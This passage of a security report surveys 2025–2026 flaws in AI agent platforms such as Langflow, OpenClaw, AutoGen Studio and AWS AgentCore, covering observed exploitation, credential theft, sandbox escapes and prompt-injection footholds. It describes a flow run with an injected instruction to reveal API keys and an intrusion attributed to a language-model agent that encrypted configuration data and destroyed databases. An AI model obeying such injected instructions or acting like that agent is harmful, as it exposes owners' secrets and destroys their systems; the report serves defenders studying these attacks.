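The chain comes from security research, and no source documents an attack that used it. In March 2026, the maintainers had no evidence that anyone had exploited the deserialization flaw, and CISA marked its exploitation as "none" in the official record at MITRE. In June, Porat and Check Point also reported no attacks, and they did not describe testing the chain on any company's live system.

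Other researchers independently discovered both flaws in November and December 2025, when many people were examining LangGraph's security. Attackers could have found them too. Companies had six months between the SQLite fix and Porat's account of the full chain, but for most of that time the public advisories gave them little reason to treat the update as urgent.

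## Langflow: flaws attackers used to steal cloud and model keys

Unlike Chainlit and LangGraph, Langflow has a long record of known attacks. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, which Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity wrote for the security company VulnCheck, lists twelve Langflow flaws that attackers had exploited by mid-August 2026. Before 2026, there was evidence of exploitation for only one of them.

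Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents. Users drag components onto a canvas and connect them to make a program called a flow. One component might call a model and another might search a database. Components contain Python code and users can write their own, so a Langflow server routinely runs code that users supply. Its security depends on who is allowed to supply that code and what the code can access. Companies typically give their Langflow servers keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and their own databases, according to *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), an account by the cloud security company Sysdig of attacks it observed.

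### A login check on one route

CVE-2025-3248, the first Langflow flaw that attackers are known to have exploited, became public on April 7, 2025, with a severity score of 9.8. Langflow's server had a route, or web address, for checking a component's code. Anyone could use it without logging in, and a crafted request could make the server run the code. VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited five days after it became public. CISA added it to the KEV catalog on May 5, according to the CISA data in Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025).

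Langflow's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.3.0 by requiring a login on that route, according to devdami's blog post *How CVE-2026-33017 Turned AI Workflows Into Remote Shells*. VulnCheck had classified the flaw as missing authentication and NVD classified it as code injection, but the login check addressed only the missing authentication. Langflow still ran users' code inside the server process with no sandbox, so any other route that accepted code without a login would be just as dangerous.

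Langflow lets the owner of a flow make it public, so that people without an account can use it. The route for building public flows therefore had to work without a login. But it also accepted a new definition of the flow from the visitor, including Python code, and the server ran that code. This flaw, CVE-2026-33017, had a severity score of 9.3. The developers couldn't add another login check without breaking public flows. However, there was no obvious reason for the route to accept a visitor's code, since the owner had already built the flow.

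Langflow's programmers declare the login requirement separately for each route. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking AI Orchestration* first examined the login code and found nothing wrong with it, then listed all the routes that didn't require a login and investigated each one. An attacker can do the same, and needs only one open route that runs code.

Many servers also had automatic login turned on, which largely defeated the login checks. With this setting, Langflow signs every visitor in as a superuser, an account with full rights, without asking for a password. It was on by default until October 2026, despite a warning in the code that it was only for development.

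In August 2026, IBM, which now owns Langflow, disclosed a similar flaw, CVE-2026-19286, in a public route for communication between agents. According to Security NEXT's Japanese news report *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026), a stranger could run code there if the operator had enabled this feature and published an agent flow that needed no login. A sandbox around users' code would have limited the damage on all of these routes, including ones that nobody had examined.

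### The first day after disclosure

Langflow's maintainers published their advisory on CVE-2026-33017 on March 17, 2026, at 20:05 UTC. Within hours, Sysdig set up honeypots (monitored decoy servers) running vulnerable versions of Langflow with several cloud providers. The first attempt to exploit the flaw came at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours after the advisory. Nobody had published a working attack by then, but the advisory named the vulnerable route and explained the mechanism, which Sysdig considers enough information for an attacker to build one.

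Over 48 hours, Sysdig recorded attacks from six internet addresses. Four sent the same automated test, which only checked whether a server would run code, and Sysdig suspects one operator ran all four. The other two used custom scripts and may also have belonged to one operator, because both sent data to the same machine. At 20:55, just under 25 hours after the advisory, one of these two began copying a honeypot's environment variables, then searched for databases and files of secrets.

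SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* raised the possibility that the visitors were security researchers. Michael Clark, Sysdig's senior director of threat research, replied that researchers don't typically download more malicious programs, as some of these visitors had tried to do. His argument is convincing for the custom scripts, but less so for the automated tests. So the 20-hour figure marks the first use of the flaw, and the clearest evidence of theft dates from a few hours later. The stolen secrets came from decoys, so the observations show what attackers wanted but not how many companies lost keys.

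Companies that updated quickly could still have been exposed. According to Penligent, public sources had suggested that version 1.8.2 fixed the flaw, but the security company JFrog reported on March 26 that it could still exploit that version. JFrog identified 1.9.0 as the fixed version, which came out on April 14, four weeks after the advisory. Until then, companies could follow Sysdig's advice to disable public flows or block the vulnerable route, and to put a firewall or a separate login in front of the whole server.

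### One operator and two flaws in June

Langflow also had a missing ownership check, CVE-2026-55255, with a severity score of 9.9. Other programs can ask Langflow to run a saved flow by name or identifier. Langflow checked that the flow belonged to the caller only when the caller gave its name. Any logged-in user could therefore run someone else's flow by giving its identifier, and the flow would run with whatever keys its owner had stored in it. The developers fixed this in version 1.9.1.

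The identifiers are random and too long to guess, so an attacker first needs another weakness that reveals them. Clark (2026), in *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255*, describes an attacker who found them in Langflow's list of flows, which disclosed more than it should have. The two weaknesses form a vulnerability chain, and Clark advises companies to treat any route that reveals identifiers as part of the ownership flaw rather than as a minor separate problem.

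Sysdig watched this operator attack one internet-facing Langflow server. On June 22, the operator made six attempts with the code-execution flaw in about six minutes, then left. The operator returned on June 25, checked whether automatic login was on, and fetched the list of flows. Twenty seconds later, the operator sent two requests that used the missing ownership check to run flows from the list, with an instruction to reveal API keys. More than six hours later, the operator tried the code-execution flaw again in roughly four more waves.

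The operator obtained flow identifiers. Some of the injected code also appears to have run, because Clark records that the server tried twice to connect to the operator's machine. But the program the server was supposed to download never arrived. Clark does not report that the two requests to other flows produced any keys.

Clark infers the missing program's purpose and the operator's motive from other attacks. The program was probably meant to add the server to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, as in other attacks that used the same code-execution flaw. The operator probably wanted to make money from the server's computing power and any keys it held. Both inferences are plausible, but Sysdig recovered no program from this server to support them.

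Sysdig found no evidence that an AI system directed the attack. The operator's software repeated the same steps in the same order in each wave and reused the same identifiers. It also retried a failed download about five times without reacting to the failure. Clark considers this typical of a fixed script. The instruction to reveal keys was also part of that script, so its plain English doesn't suggest that the attacker used a language model.

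This was the first known exploitation of the missing ownership check, but attackers had already used the code-execution flaw thousands of times. Clark attributes the difference to effort, since an attacker needed only a network connection to the server to exploit the code-execution flaw. The scores don't reflect this difference, and they vary by source. VulnCheck gives the missing ownership check 8.4 rather than 9.9.

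### Single-user and shared deployments

Which flaw is more dangerous depends on how a company runs Langflow. Suppose the online shop runs its own server, and one engineer builds all the flows. An attacker who exploits the code-execution flaw controls the Langflow process and can read its database, environment variables and files. The missing ownership check gives the attacker nothing more, because they can already reach every flow and key on the server.

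Suppose the shop instead rents Langflow from a hosting company that serves hundreds of customers. The host runs each customer's flows in a separate, sandboxed worker process. An attacker can open an account and use the code-execution flaw, but the code runs in the attacker's own worker. To reach the shop's keys that way, the attacker would have to break out of the sandbox or find a route through the host's internal network.

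Because the ownership check is missing, the attacker doesn't need to do either. The attacker requests a run of the shop's flow, and the service runs it normally, using the shop's credentials. The isolation between workers remains intact. Langflow is a confused deputy here because it uses its permission to run the shop's flow on behalf of an attacker who lacks that permission.

| | Code-execution flaw, CVE-2026-33017 | Missing ownership check, CVE-2026-55255 |
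|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A network connection to the server | A login and the identifier of another user's flow |
| Gain on a single-user server | The process, its database, settings and files | Nothing further |
| Gain on a shared service with isolated workers | Control of the attacker's own worker | Use of other tenants' flows, with those tenants' credentials |
| What a defender might notice | Unusual code in a request | An ordinary request for the wrong user's flow |

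Clark also points out that attacks exploiting the missing ownership check are harder to detect. Security software can look for suspicious code, but a request for another tenant's flow looks normal unless the software can check who owns the flow.

The comparison is based on how the two flaws work, not on an observed theft between tenants, and it assumes that the host isolates its workers. If several teams share a Langflow server without that isolation, the code-execution flaw exposes all their flows, as it would on a single-user server. Sandboxes and ownership checks therefore protect against different attacks, and a shared service needs both.

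### From a Langflow server to an AWS account

The best-documented use of a stolen key dates from May 5, 2026. Clark (2026), in *NATS-as-C2*, describes an operator who spent that morning attacking other AI software before turning to a Langflow server:

- At 09:12 UTC, the operator exploited CVE-2026-33017 and copied the server's environment variables, which included an AWS key.
- At 09:21, nine minutes later, the operator used the key to ask AWS which identity it belonged to, and AWS accepted the request.
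- Until 13:39, the operator tried the key on eleven AWS services, including storage, virtual machines, billing and the system that manages permissions.
- At 14:03, the operator returned to the Langflow server and tried to install a program there.

The operator also tried to run models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. The thief uses the models or sells access to them, and the key's owner pays. Clark does not say whether any model responded, and he does not describe the operator copying data from the account. The evidence shows that the key worked and that the operator searched widely for what it could do.

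The operator had moved from environment variables to the cloud by the same route that Zaban and Shani described for Chainlit. Version 2 of Amazon's metadata service does not block this route. Sysdig recommends limiting which systems a Langflow server can contact, usually to the model provider and a few databases. This restriction would have hindered the program the operator tried to install, but the operator could still have used the AWS key from another machine.

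The program was part of a system called KeyHunter, which searches public code-sharing sites for keys and tests whether they work. The operator limited each copy of the program so that it could report results but not read the operator's commands or see other copies' work. Clark calls this the principle of least privilege applied to a botnet. The operator also tried to escape from the Langflow container by exploiting known flaws in Linux, but Clark does not report that this succeeded.

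VulnCheck observed another credential theft on one of its decoys, a server with automatic login switched on. The attacker exploited CVE-2026-5027, which lets an attacker write files outside the intended folder and so run code. The decoy went online on May 12, and the attacker controlled it by May 20. Ten days later, the attacker ran a program that collected credentials for about 20 seconds and sent them to another machine. Reiter and colleagues suspect that the attacker wanted wider access to a company's systems, but they did not trace any later use of the credentials.

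In July 2026, Sysdig reported an intrusion that it attributed to an AI system. It named the operator JADEPUFFER and called the attack the first documented case of ransomware run from start to finish by a language model. The agent got in through CVE-2025-3248, a flaw that Langflow's developers had fixed more than a year earlier. *JADEPUFFER* (Kumar, 2026), a summary for the security company Securonix, reports that the attack needed no new exploit. The agent found secrets that the Langflow process could read, exploited weak controls on file storage, and reached a service that held configuration data. It then encrypted configuration data and destroyed databases.

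JADEPUFFER reappeared in September, when Microsoft linked it to an 18-hour attack on customers of its Azure cloud. The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026) reports that the attackers used compromised service principals, which are identities for programs, to delete most of the storage accounts they targeted. The link does not establish that those identities came from a Langflow server, but the attack shows how much damage attackers can do with a program's cloud identity when it has the right to delete storage.

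### Attacks in the second half of 2026

By August, Reiter and colleagues had recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks on VulnCheck's decoys through CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027. Because the decoys are deliberately vulnerable, this figure measures how active attackers are, not how many companies they have compromised. VulnCheck also found hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers still on the internet. In June, Clark had estimated that about 7,000 servers were under attack through CVE-2026-33017. The two server counts cover different dates and measure different things, so they don't show how many servers companies repaired in between.

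Some attackers wanted only computing power. One entered a VulnCheck decoy through CVE-2025-3248 in April 2026, more than a year after the fix, and began mining cryptocurrency there in May. The attacker later switched off the system's audit log, exploited CVE-2026-0769 on the same machine, and used it to look for other targets.

CISA had listed six Langflow flaws by the end of October. VulnCheck keeps its own catalog of exploited flaws, and its dates are often earlier:

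| Flaw | VulnCheck's description | Listed by VulnCheck | Listed by CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Missing authentication | April 12, 2025 | May 5, 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Origin validation error | January 23, 2026 | May 21, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | Inclusion of code from an untrusted source | February 14, 2026 | July 21, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Code injection | March 19, 2026 | March 25, 2026 |
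| CVE-2026-55255 | Missing ownership check | June 26, 2026 | July 7, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Code injection | August 4, 2026 | August 4, 2026 |

CISA had already listed a flaw in an agent platform, CVE-2025-3248, fourteen months before its July 7 entry for the missing ownership check. It listed CVE-2026-0770 five months after VulnCheck flagged it. At the end of October, its catalog still did not include CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027, which attackers used heavily on VulnCheck's decoys.

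Attackers took much longer to exploit CVE-2026-0768, another flaw that lets them run code without logging in. Trend Micro researchers reported it in July 2025, and it became public on January 9, 2026. GCVE's *CVE-2026-0768* (2026) dates the first known exploitation to August 29, nearly eight months later. Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* reports that Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck wrote that the company's decoys had detected more than 50 attempts in one morning. She knew of no public demonstration of the attack.

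The flaw is in the code validator of Langflow's component editor, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*. GCVE lists version 1.4.2 as affected, a later version than the one that added a login check to code validation in 2025. The attacker's code runs as root, the account with full control of a Linux system. But on Sysdig's honeypots in March, Langflow ran under an ordinary account, which would have given an attacker less control of the machine but still exposed the keys in the environment variables.

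Sysdig argues that companies now have hours rather than weeks to respond to a new flaw. It cites figures from the Zero Day Clock project that put the median time from disclosure to exploitation at 771 days in 2018 and only hours in 2024, while companies take about 20 days to install a fix. CVE-2026-33017 fits that pattern, but CVE-2026-0768 does not. Companies can't count on a long delay before exploitation, and a flaw that attackers have ignored for months can suddenly become urgent.

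Another flaw, CVE-2026-33497, let strangers read files on servers running Langflow versions before 1.7.1, including the key that signs Langflow's login tokens. With that key, an attacker could forge a login, as in the Chainlit case. The security company CrowdSec counted 275 IP addresses that tried to exploit the flaw between August 19 and 31 (*CVE-2026-33497*, 2026). It advises operators to replace the key after updating.

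Attacks continued into October, when eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported attempts to exploit a critical code-execution flaw. At the end of that month, IBM disclosed two more critical flaws, both with a score of 9.8, that attackers can exploit without an account. One allows them to bypass authentication and the other to run code. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), the flaws affect every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Neither was in the KEV catalog as of October 30, but a public testing tool already included a module that uses the authentication bypass to list a server's tools without logging in.

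IBM attributed one of the flaws in the same bulletin to an incomplete earlier fix to automatic login. Version 1.13.0, released on October 22, turns automatic login off by default and is the only version that fixes the new flaws. Version 1.12.8, which Langflow's developers released the same day, is still vulnerable. IBM offers no workaround for servers that can't be updated.

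## OpenClaw: leaving the sandbox and becoming the owner

The security company Cyera found four flaws in OpenClaw that an attacker could use once malicious code is running in the agent's sandbox, whereas the Langflow attackers broke in from the internet. The flaws could let the code reach files outside the sandbox, collect secrets and gain the rights of the agent's owner. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) publicized the flaws on May 15, about three weeks after OpenClaw's developers fixed them.

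OpenClaw connects a model to its owner's files, accounts and command shell. The owner usually talks to it through a messaging service such as Telegram or Discord. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) dates OpenClaw's first release to November 24, 2025, and counts 366,200 stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Cyera, companies also use it for IT support, office workflows and customer service.

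### One gateway for one owner

The central part of OpenClaw is the gateway, a process that holds the messaging connections, settings and credentials, and passes on the agent's tool requests. By default it accepts connections only from programs on the same machine.

The developers designed OpenClaw's gateway for one operator, or for a team whose members trust each other. Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares that agent's authority, so people who don't trust each other need separate gateways. The developers don't count prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. They write that in most failures, "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

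According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing is off by default, and the agent runs commands on the gateway's machine without asking first. An owner can switch on one of several sandboxes, such as OpenShell, which runs the agent's commands in a separate environment while OpenClaw's gateway and its plugins stay outside.

Two of the four flaws Cyera reported were in the code that handles files for OpenShell, so they affected owners who had taken the extra precaution of using a sandbox. With the default settings, the agent runs commands outside a sandbox, so an attacker who gets it to run a command doesn't need to escape one.

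### What each flaw broke

Code in the OpenShell sandbox is supposed to write files only inside one permitted folder. A time-of-check time-of-use race let an attacker redirect a write outside that folder after OpenClaw had checked its destination. Cyera gives the flaw, CVE-2026-44112, a score of 9.6 because an attacker could use it to change settings on the host or leave a backdoor there.

CVE-2026-44113 was the same mistake in the code for reading files. It could expose system files, credentials and source code on the host.

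CVE-2026-44115 could expose secrets, such as keys and tokens, stored in environment variables. An owner can restrict the agent to a list of approved commands, and OpenClaw checks the text of each command before the shell runs it. But a shell can replace parts of a command with the values of environment variables, and OpenClaw's check missed one place where this happens. GCVE's *GHSA-X3H8-JRGH-P8JX* (2026) explains that an approved command could look safer than what the shell then ran. The command's output could include those secrets.

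The last flaw, CVE-2026-44118, let a program that was not the owner's act as if it were.

| Flaw | Limit that failed | Cyera's score | Other published scores | How the developers fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44112 | Writing only inside the permitted folder | 9.6 | 5.3, 6.0, 6.3, 8.4 | OpenClaw checks the real destination and refuses unsafe links |
| CVE-2026-44113 | Reading only inside the permitted folder | 7.7 | 6.3, 6.8 | OpenClaw opens the file first, then checks the opened file |
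| CVE-2026-44115 | Running only commands whose text had passed the check | 8.8 | | The check now covers the part it had overlooked |
| CVE-2026-44118 | Owner-only functions | 7.8 | 8.5 | OpenClaw determines ownership from the caller's token |

The scores for the writing flaw range from medium to critical. OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026), which reproduces GitHub's advisory, has the two lowest scores. GitHub assumed that the attack is difficult, the attacker already has some access, and the damage stays within the vulnerable component. The 8.4 score in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-44112* is also based on an attacker with some prior access, but the attack is considered easy and able to seriously harm other systems.

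Neither set of assumptions fits Cyera's account well. The attacker must win a race condition, which supports GitHub's view that the attack is difficult. But a sandbox is meant to protect the host, so a write to the host does damage beyond the sandbox. An owner who relied on GitHub's "moderate" label could easily have underestimated the flaw.

### Accepting a caller's own claim to be the owner

Some of OpenClaw's functions are for the owner only, such as changing the gateway's configuration, scheduling tasks and managing where commands run. Other programs on the machine, including ones the agent starts, can contact OpenClaw through a local Model Context Protocol connection. Each caller needs a token, a secret string that authorizes it to connect.

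OpenClaw checked the caller's token, but it relied on a flag in the caller's own request to decide whether the caller was the owner. It didn't compare that flag with the session the token belonged to, so a program with an ordinary token could claim to be the owner and OpenClaw would accept the claim. In the online shop, this would be like letting Dana log in with her own password and then tick a box marked "manager" on her refund request.

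The flaw comes from treating authentication as authorization. The token established that the caller was allowed to connect, but nothing verified that it had the owner's rights. The design probably seemed reasonable while OpenClaw's own code wrote every request, because that code would set the flag correctly. It became unsafe once the agent could run someone else's code on the same machine. OSV's *CVE-2026-44118* (2026) classifies the flaw as requiring local access and low privileges, which code running on behalf of an agent tends to have.

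OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw by issuing separate tokens to owners and non-owners. According to their advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Flaws* (2026), OpenClaw now determines ownership only from the token that authenticated the request. A caller without the owner's token can therefore no longer gain owner access by claiming to be the owner. The fix still depends on keeping the owner's token away from code that the agent runs.

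Another flaw in the same local connection became public on July 2. It let non-owners skip both the rules that reserve certain tools for the owner and the checks meant to run before each tool call, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-53818* (2026). Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-53818* lists all versions before 2026.4.24 as affected, including 2026.4.22, the version that fixed Cyera's four flaws, so owners who had installed that fix had to update again.

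### From a foothold to lasting control

Cyera describes an attack in four stages:

- Foothold: a malicious plugin, a prompt injection or some other compromised input gets code running inside the OpenShell sandbox.
- Data access: the code uses the reading flaw and the secrets flaw to collect files, keys and tokens.
- Owner rights: it uses the ownership flaw to take control of the agent.
- Persistence: it uses the writing flaw to leave a backdoor, alter the configuration or change how the agent behaves later.

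None of the four flaws gives an attacker the initial foothold in the sandbox. This limits the chain, but less than it would for most programs, because OpenClaw runs code as part of its normal work and the text it reads can come from strangers. An attacker may only need to get the model to run something in the sandbox, where the owner expects untrusted code to be harmless.

The word "chain" also suggests a stricter order than Cyera describes. Cyera says an attacker can use three of the flaws in parallel from the same foothold. Once the attacker has that foothold, the flaws add different kinds of access. Fixing the reading flaw alone would have protected some files but left the ownership and writing flaws open.

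Cyera adds that each step can look like normal agent behavior to security software. An agent that reads files, runs commands and changes its own schedule is doing what its owner installed it to do. A defender would need to know who was entitled to make each request, as with the missing ownership check in Langflow.

There is no public evidence that attackers used the chain. A May 7 assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-44115* lists no known exploitation of the secrets flaw and marks the attack as hard to automate. That assessment predates Cyera's publication by eight days.

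### Counts of exposed servers

Cyera counted about 65,000 OpenClaw servers on the public internet using the search engine Shodan and about 180,000 using ZoomEye, a similar engine. Adding the two figures would probably count many servers twice, because both engines scan the same internet. The higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because each engine identifies a server's software from its responses, and that identification can be wrong.

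Other counts differ even more:

| Date in 2026 | Who counted or reported | Servers exposed | Servers reported as exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Censys | 21,639 | |
| Early in the year | SecurityScorecard | 28,663 | 12,812 |
| Late March | Reports cited in *ASTELD* | More than 500,000 | More than 15,000 |
| May | Cyera, using Shodan | About 65,000 | |
| May | Cyera, using ZoomEye | About 180,000 | |

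Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes a search for control pages whose titles used two of OpenClaw's earlier names, so the count would miss a server with a different title. The SecurityScorecard figures come from Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* and count internet addresses. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, gives the March figures second-hand. By SecurityScorecard's count, about 45% of the exposed servers were open to remote code execution through earlier flaws, while the March figures imply about 3%. The two counts of exploitable servers are still quite close, so much of the disagreement is about how many servers to call exposed.

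An exposed server may run a corrected version or require a login. Exposure is an especially poor guide to risk from Cyera's four flaws, because the attacker needs code running inside the installation. A laptop that accepted no connections from the internet was still at risk if its owner used OpenShell and installed a malicious plugin, while a public server without OpenShell could not have the two file flaws. A count of installations that used OpenShell would be more useful, but nobody has published one.

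Exposure still matters for other attacks. *ASTELD* attributes it to misconfigured containers, cloud installations and owners' deliberate choices, all of which let strangers reach a gateway designed for local use.

### Patches and Cyera's advice

Cyera researcher Vladimir Tokarev reported the flaws in April 2026, and OpenClaw's developers fixed all four in version 2026.4.22. OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026) describes the fix for the reading flaw. OpenClaw now checks the opened file, which is the sound way to fix such races.

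OpenClaw's developers had already repaired this boundary twice that spring. In March, GitLab's *GHSA-mj4p-rc52-m843* (2026) described another race, in which the sandbox's file-handling code could create a temporary file outside the permitted folder. In April, OSV's *GHSA-cwf8-44x6-32c2* (2026) reported an escape from OpenShell through its file synchronization with the host, with a score of 9.6. All these flaws arose where OpenClaw moves files between the sandbox and the host. This code has to work on both sides of the boundary, so a small mistake in it can undo the sandbox's isolation.

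Cyera advises that, within a day, owners install the update, put any internet-facing OpenClaw server behind a login or firewall, and replace every key and token OpenClaw could reach. Within a week, they should work out what each agent can access and reduce it, review plugins before installing them, and place OpenClaw on a separate part of the network with limited outgoing connections. Cyera also recommends managing an agent like a service account, a privileged account that companies create for programs.

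Cyera has a commercial reason to stress the danger. It sells software that finds exposed agents and tracks what data they can reach, and its account of the flaws ends by promoting that software. But most of its advice doesn't require its products, and reducing access would also help against undiscovered flaws. Replacing every secret within a day is harder to justify for an owner who never used OpenShell or the list of approved commands and has seen no sign of an attack.

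OpenClaw's developers now offer a more restrictive setup for coding tasks. The agent works on a temporary cloud machine that holds no permanent model, GitHub or cloud keys. It receives credentials that expire after ten minutes, and the gateway makes the calls to the model. Code that took over such a machine could steal much less than Cyera describes.

### AutoGen Studio and local connections

In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported a technique it named AutoJack, in which a web page could make AutoGen Studio run programs on a developer's computer. AutoGen Studio is Microsoft's interface for trying out agents built with AutoGen, a framework from Microsoft Research. An attacker needed no earlier access to the computer, only an agent running on it that would open the attacker's page.

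The chain combined three weaknesses in a local connection that AutoGen Studio uses to start tools. The first was in how it checked where requests came from. A browser labels this type of connection with the site whose page opened it, and AutoGen Studio accepted only labels for the local machine. This is a standard way to stop a hostile site from reaching a local program through a developer's browser. According to Microsoft, the check failed when an agent's browser opened a hostile page, because anything the agent loads takes on the machine's local identity.

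Microsoft says that a developer's browser would label the connection with the hostile site's name, but doesn't explain why an agent's browser would label it differently. Microsoft ran its demonstration on a single workstation, so the result may depend on where the test page was hosted.

The other two weaknesses are clearer. AutoGen Studio's general login check skipped this connection and left that check to the code handling it, but that code never checked. Switching on logins therefore protected other parts of the program but not this connection. The connection also let the caller choose which program to start, with no list of permitted programs.

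Microsoft's test agent summarized web pages. When it opened a hostile page, code on that page made AutoGen Studio launch the calculator on the developer's desktop, a harmless stand-in for any program the developer's account could run. The model's only part in the attack was opening the page, which its task required. Microsoft acknowledges that its prompt injection filter might catch the instruction to visit a page but would not stop code on the page from running.

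The developers fixed the source code by applying the normal login check and storing the choice of program on the server, where the caller cannot alter it. The Hacker News (2026) examined the packages on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and found the flaw in two pre-release versions, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, although Microsoft had said it never appeared in a release there. A standard installation would not have included either version, so probably few people were at risk. Those who had chosen a pre-release had to use the updated source code, because no corrected package was available at the time. Microsoft reported no attacks.

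AutoGen Studio and OpenClaw both relied too much on what a local caller said about itself. OpenClaw required a valid token but then accepted a caller's false claim to be the owner, while AutoGen Studio required no token on this connection. A local connection was once reasonable evidence that the computer's user had started the program making it. Agents weaken that evidence because they bring outside pages, plugins and code onto the machine.

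Microsoft therefore recommends requiring a login on every local control connection and allowing each connection to start only listed programs. It also suggests running the browsing agent under a different account from the developer's, or in a separate container or virtual machine. That way, an attacker who controls the agent doesn't automatically get the developer's files and passwords. Microsoft, too, uses its report to promote security products, but none of these measures requires them.

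### How common such faults are

Microsoft expects the same pattern in other agent tools. The source-code audit by Zhang and colleagues covers a broader range of faults, but only in OpenClaw. They collected all 602 security advisories OpenClaw published between January 31 and May 15, 2026. They dropped 130 because they couldn't recover the corrected code and 26 because their tools had no code to scan, leaving 446. According to an appendix, only 365 advisories had a reference to the correction, which is hard to reconcile with the 446.

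Of the 446 flaws, 12 were rated critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. The largest group was 77 authorization bypasses, where a caller gets around a check on what it may do. Another 31 let a caller reach files outside a permitted folder, 30 let input run as a command, and 10 were race conditions of the type Cyera found in OpenShell. Authorization and file-access flaws were therefore common in OpenClaw, well beyond the four flaws Cyera reported.

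Zhang and colleagues then tested whether automatic tools could find such flaws. They used two widely available code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, first with the scanners' general rules, then with added rules written for agents. They based the added rules on 229 advisories published before April 1 and tested them on 217 later ones.

| Scanner | Later flaws found with general rules | Later flaws found with the agent rules added |
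|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The improvement is large, and the rules worked about as well on the later flaws as on those used to write them. But the test was generous because it counted a flaw as found if the scanner produced any warning in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw, even if the warning was about something else.

On OpenClaw's full code in June, the two scanners produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings with the added rules. One reviewer examined 25 from each and judged that 6 of the 50 matched the weakness the rule described. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different scanner, which produced 680 warnings for OpenClaw and classified 615 of them as probably false. Many of those concerned the broad rights that OpenClaw deliberately gives to plugins. The number of warnings is therefore a poor measure of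 how many flaws remain.

The scanners also did worst where correct code depends on what the developers intended. Neither found more than 60% of the missing ownership checks. A scanner can detect a file operation with no check near it, but the code alone doesn't show who is supposed to own a conversation.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 advisories up to April 15. Most of these must also be in Zhang and colleagues' collection, so the two studies are not independent evidence. The advisories came in three waves of 73, 150 and 247 as more researchers examined the project, so a less popular agent could have as many faults but far fewer advisories.

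Zhang and colleagues mention Nanobot as a similar agent but didn't test it. They expect their categories to apply to other local agents because these also build prompts, run tools and check permissions. That is plausible, and AutoGen Studio provides one example from a different developer, but nobody has yet measured how often other agents have these faults.

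## Amazon, Google and Microsoft: agent services that lend their permissions

Microsoft's advice after AutoJack included running a browsing agent in its own container or virtual machine. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and running agents that AWS released as a preview in July 2025, already gives each session its own small virtual machine. The researchers who examined AgentCore in 2025 and 2026 found that a machine can hold cloud permissions, which anyone allowed to run code inside it can use. They did not report breaking out of these machines into other customers' systems.

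### A small machine with its own role

AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* explains that each session's machine has separate memory and files, and that AWS destroys the machine when the session ends. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* describes four parts of AgentCore that work this way:

- Runtime runs the program a customer has written for an agent.
- Harness is a ready-made agent loop built on Runtime.
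- Code Interpreter runs code, often code that a model has just written.
- Browser lets an agent use web pages.

A customer must choose an execution role when creating a Runtime or a Harness, but the role is optional for a custom Code Interpreter or Browser. AgentCore supplies the role's temporary credentials through a metadata service inside the virtual machine (VM), and the agent uses them to call a model or open a file in cloud storage. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM can access these credentials".

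Sonrai Security, a cloud security company, first described the consequences in 2025. AWS presents Code Interpreter as a tool for agents, but Sonrai's *AWS AgentCore* points out that a person or program with the right permissions can also call it without an agent. The code they submit runs with the interpreter's role.

BeyondTrust, which sells software for managing privileged accounts, extended the finding to all four parts in 2026. For Runtime and Harness, a single permission is enough. It is called `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand`, and it lets the holder run shell commands in the agent's machine. AWS intends it for routine jobs such as running tests. The commands go straight to the machine, so the model never receives them and the agent's safety filters never check them. They also run as root, even if the developer set the agent's own program to run under a weaker account. AWS acknowledges this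 and says "the IAM permission is the access gate". (IAM is Amazon's system for managing identities and permissions.)

An attacker can also create a new AgentCore resource instead of using an existing one. This requires more permissions, including `iam:PassRole`, which lets someone assign a role to a service, but the attacker can then choose the most powerful role that AgentCore is allowed to use.

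### An example with two permission lists

Suppose the online shop sets up a Code Interpreter so its agent can draw sales charts. Omar, a contractor who maintains the product pages, helped test it and still has permission to run code in it.

| Action | Omar's own permissions | The interpreter's role |
|---|---|---|
| Run code in the interpreter | Yes | No |
| Read the product catalogue | Yes | Yes |
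| Read the customer order files | No | Yes |
| Write to the reports folder | No | Yes |
| Issue refunds | No | No |

If Omar tries to open the order files himself, AWS refuses. But he can submit a short program that opens them from inside the interpreter. AWS then checks the interpreter's role, which has access, and the program returns the files to Omar. In practice, he can do everything marked "Yes" in either column. He still can't issue refunds, because neither column allows it.

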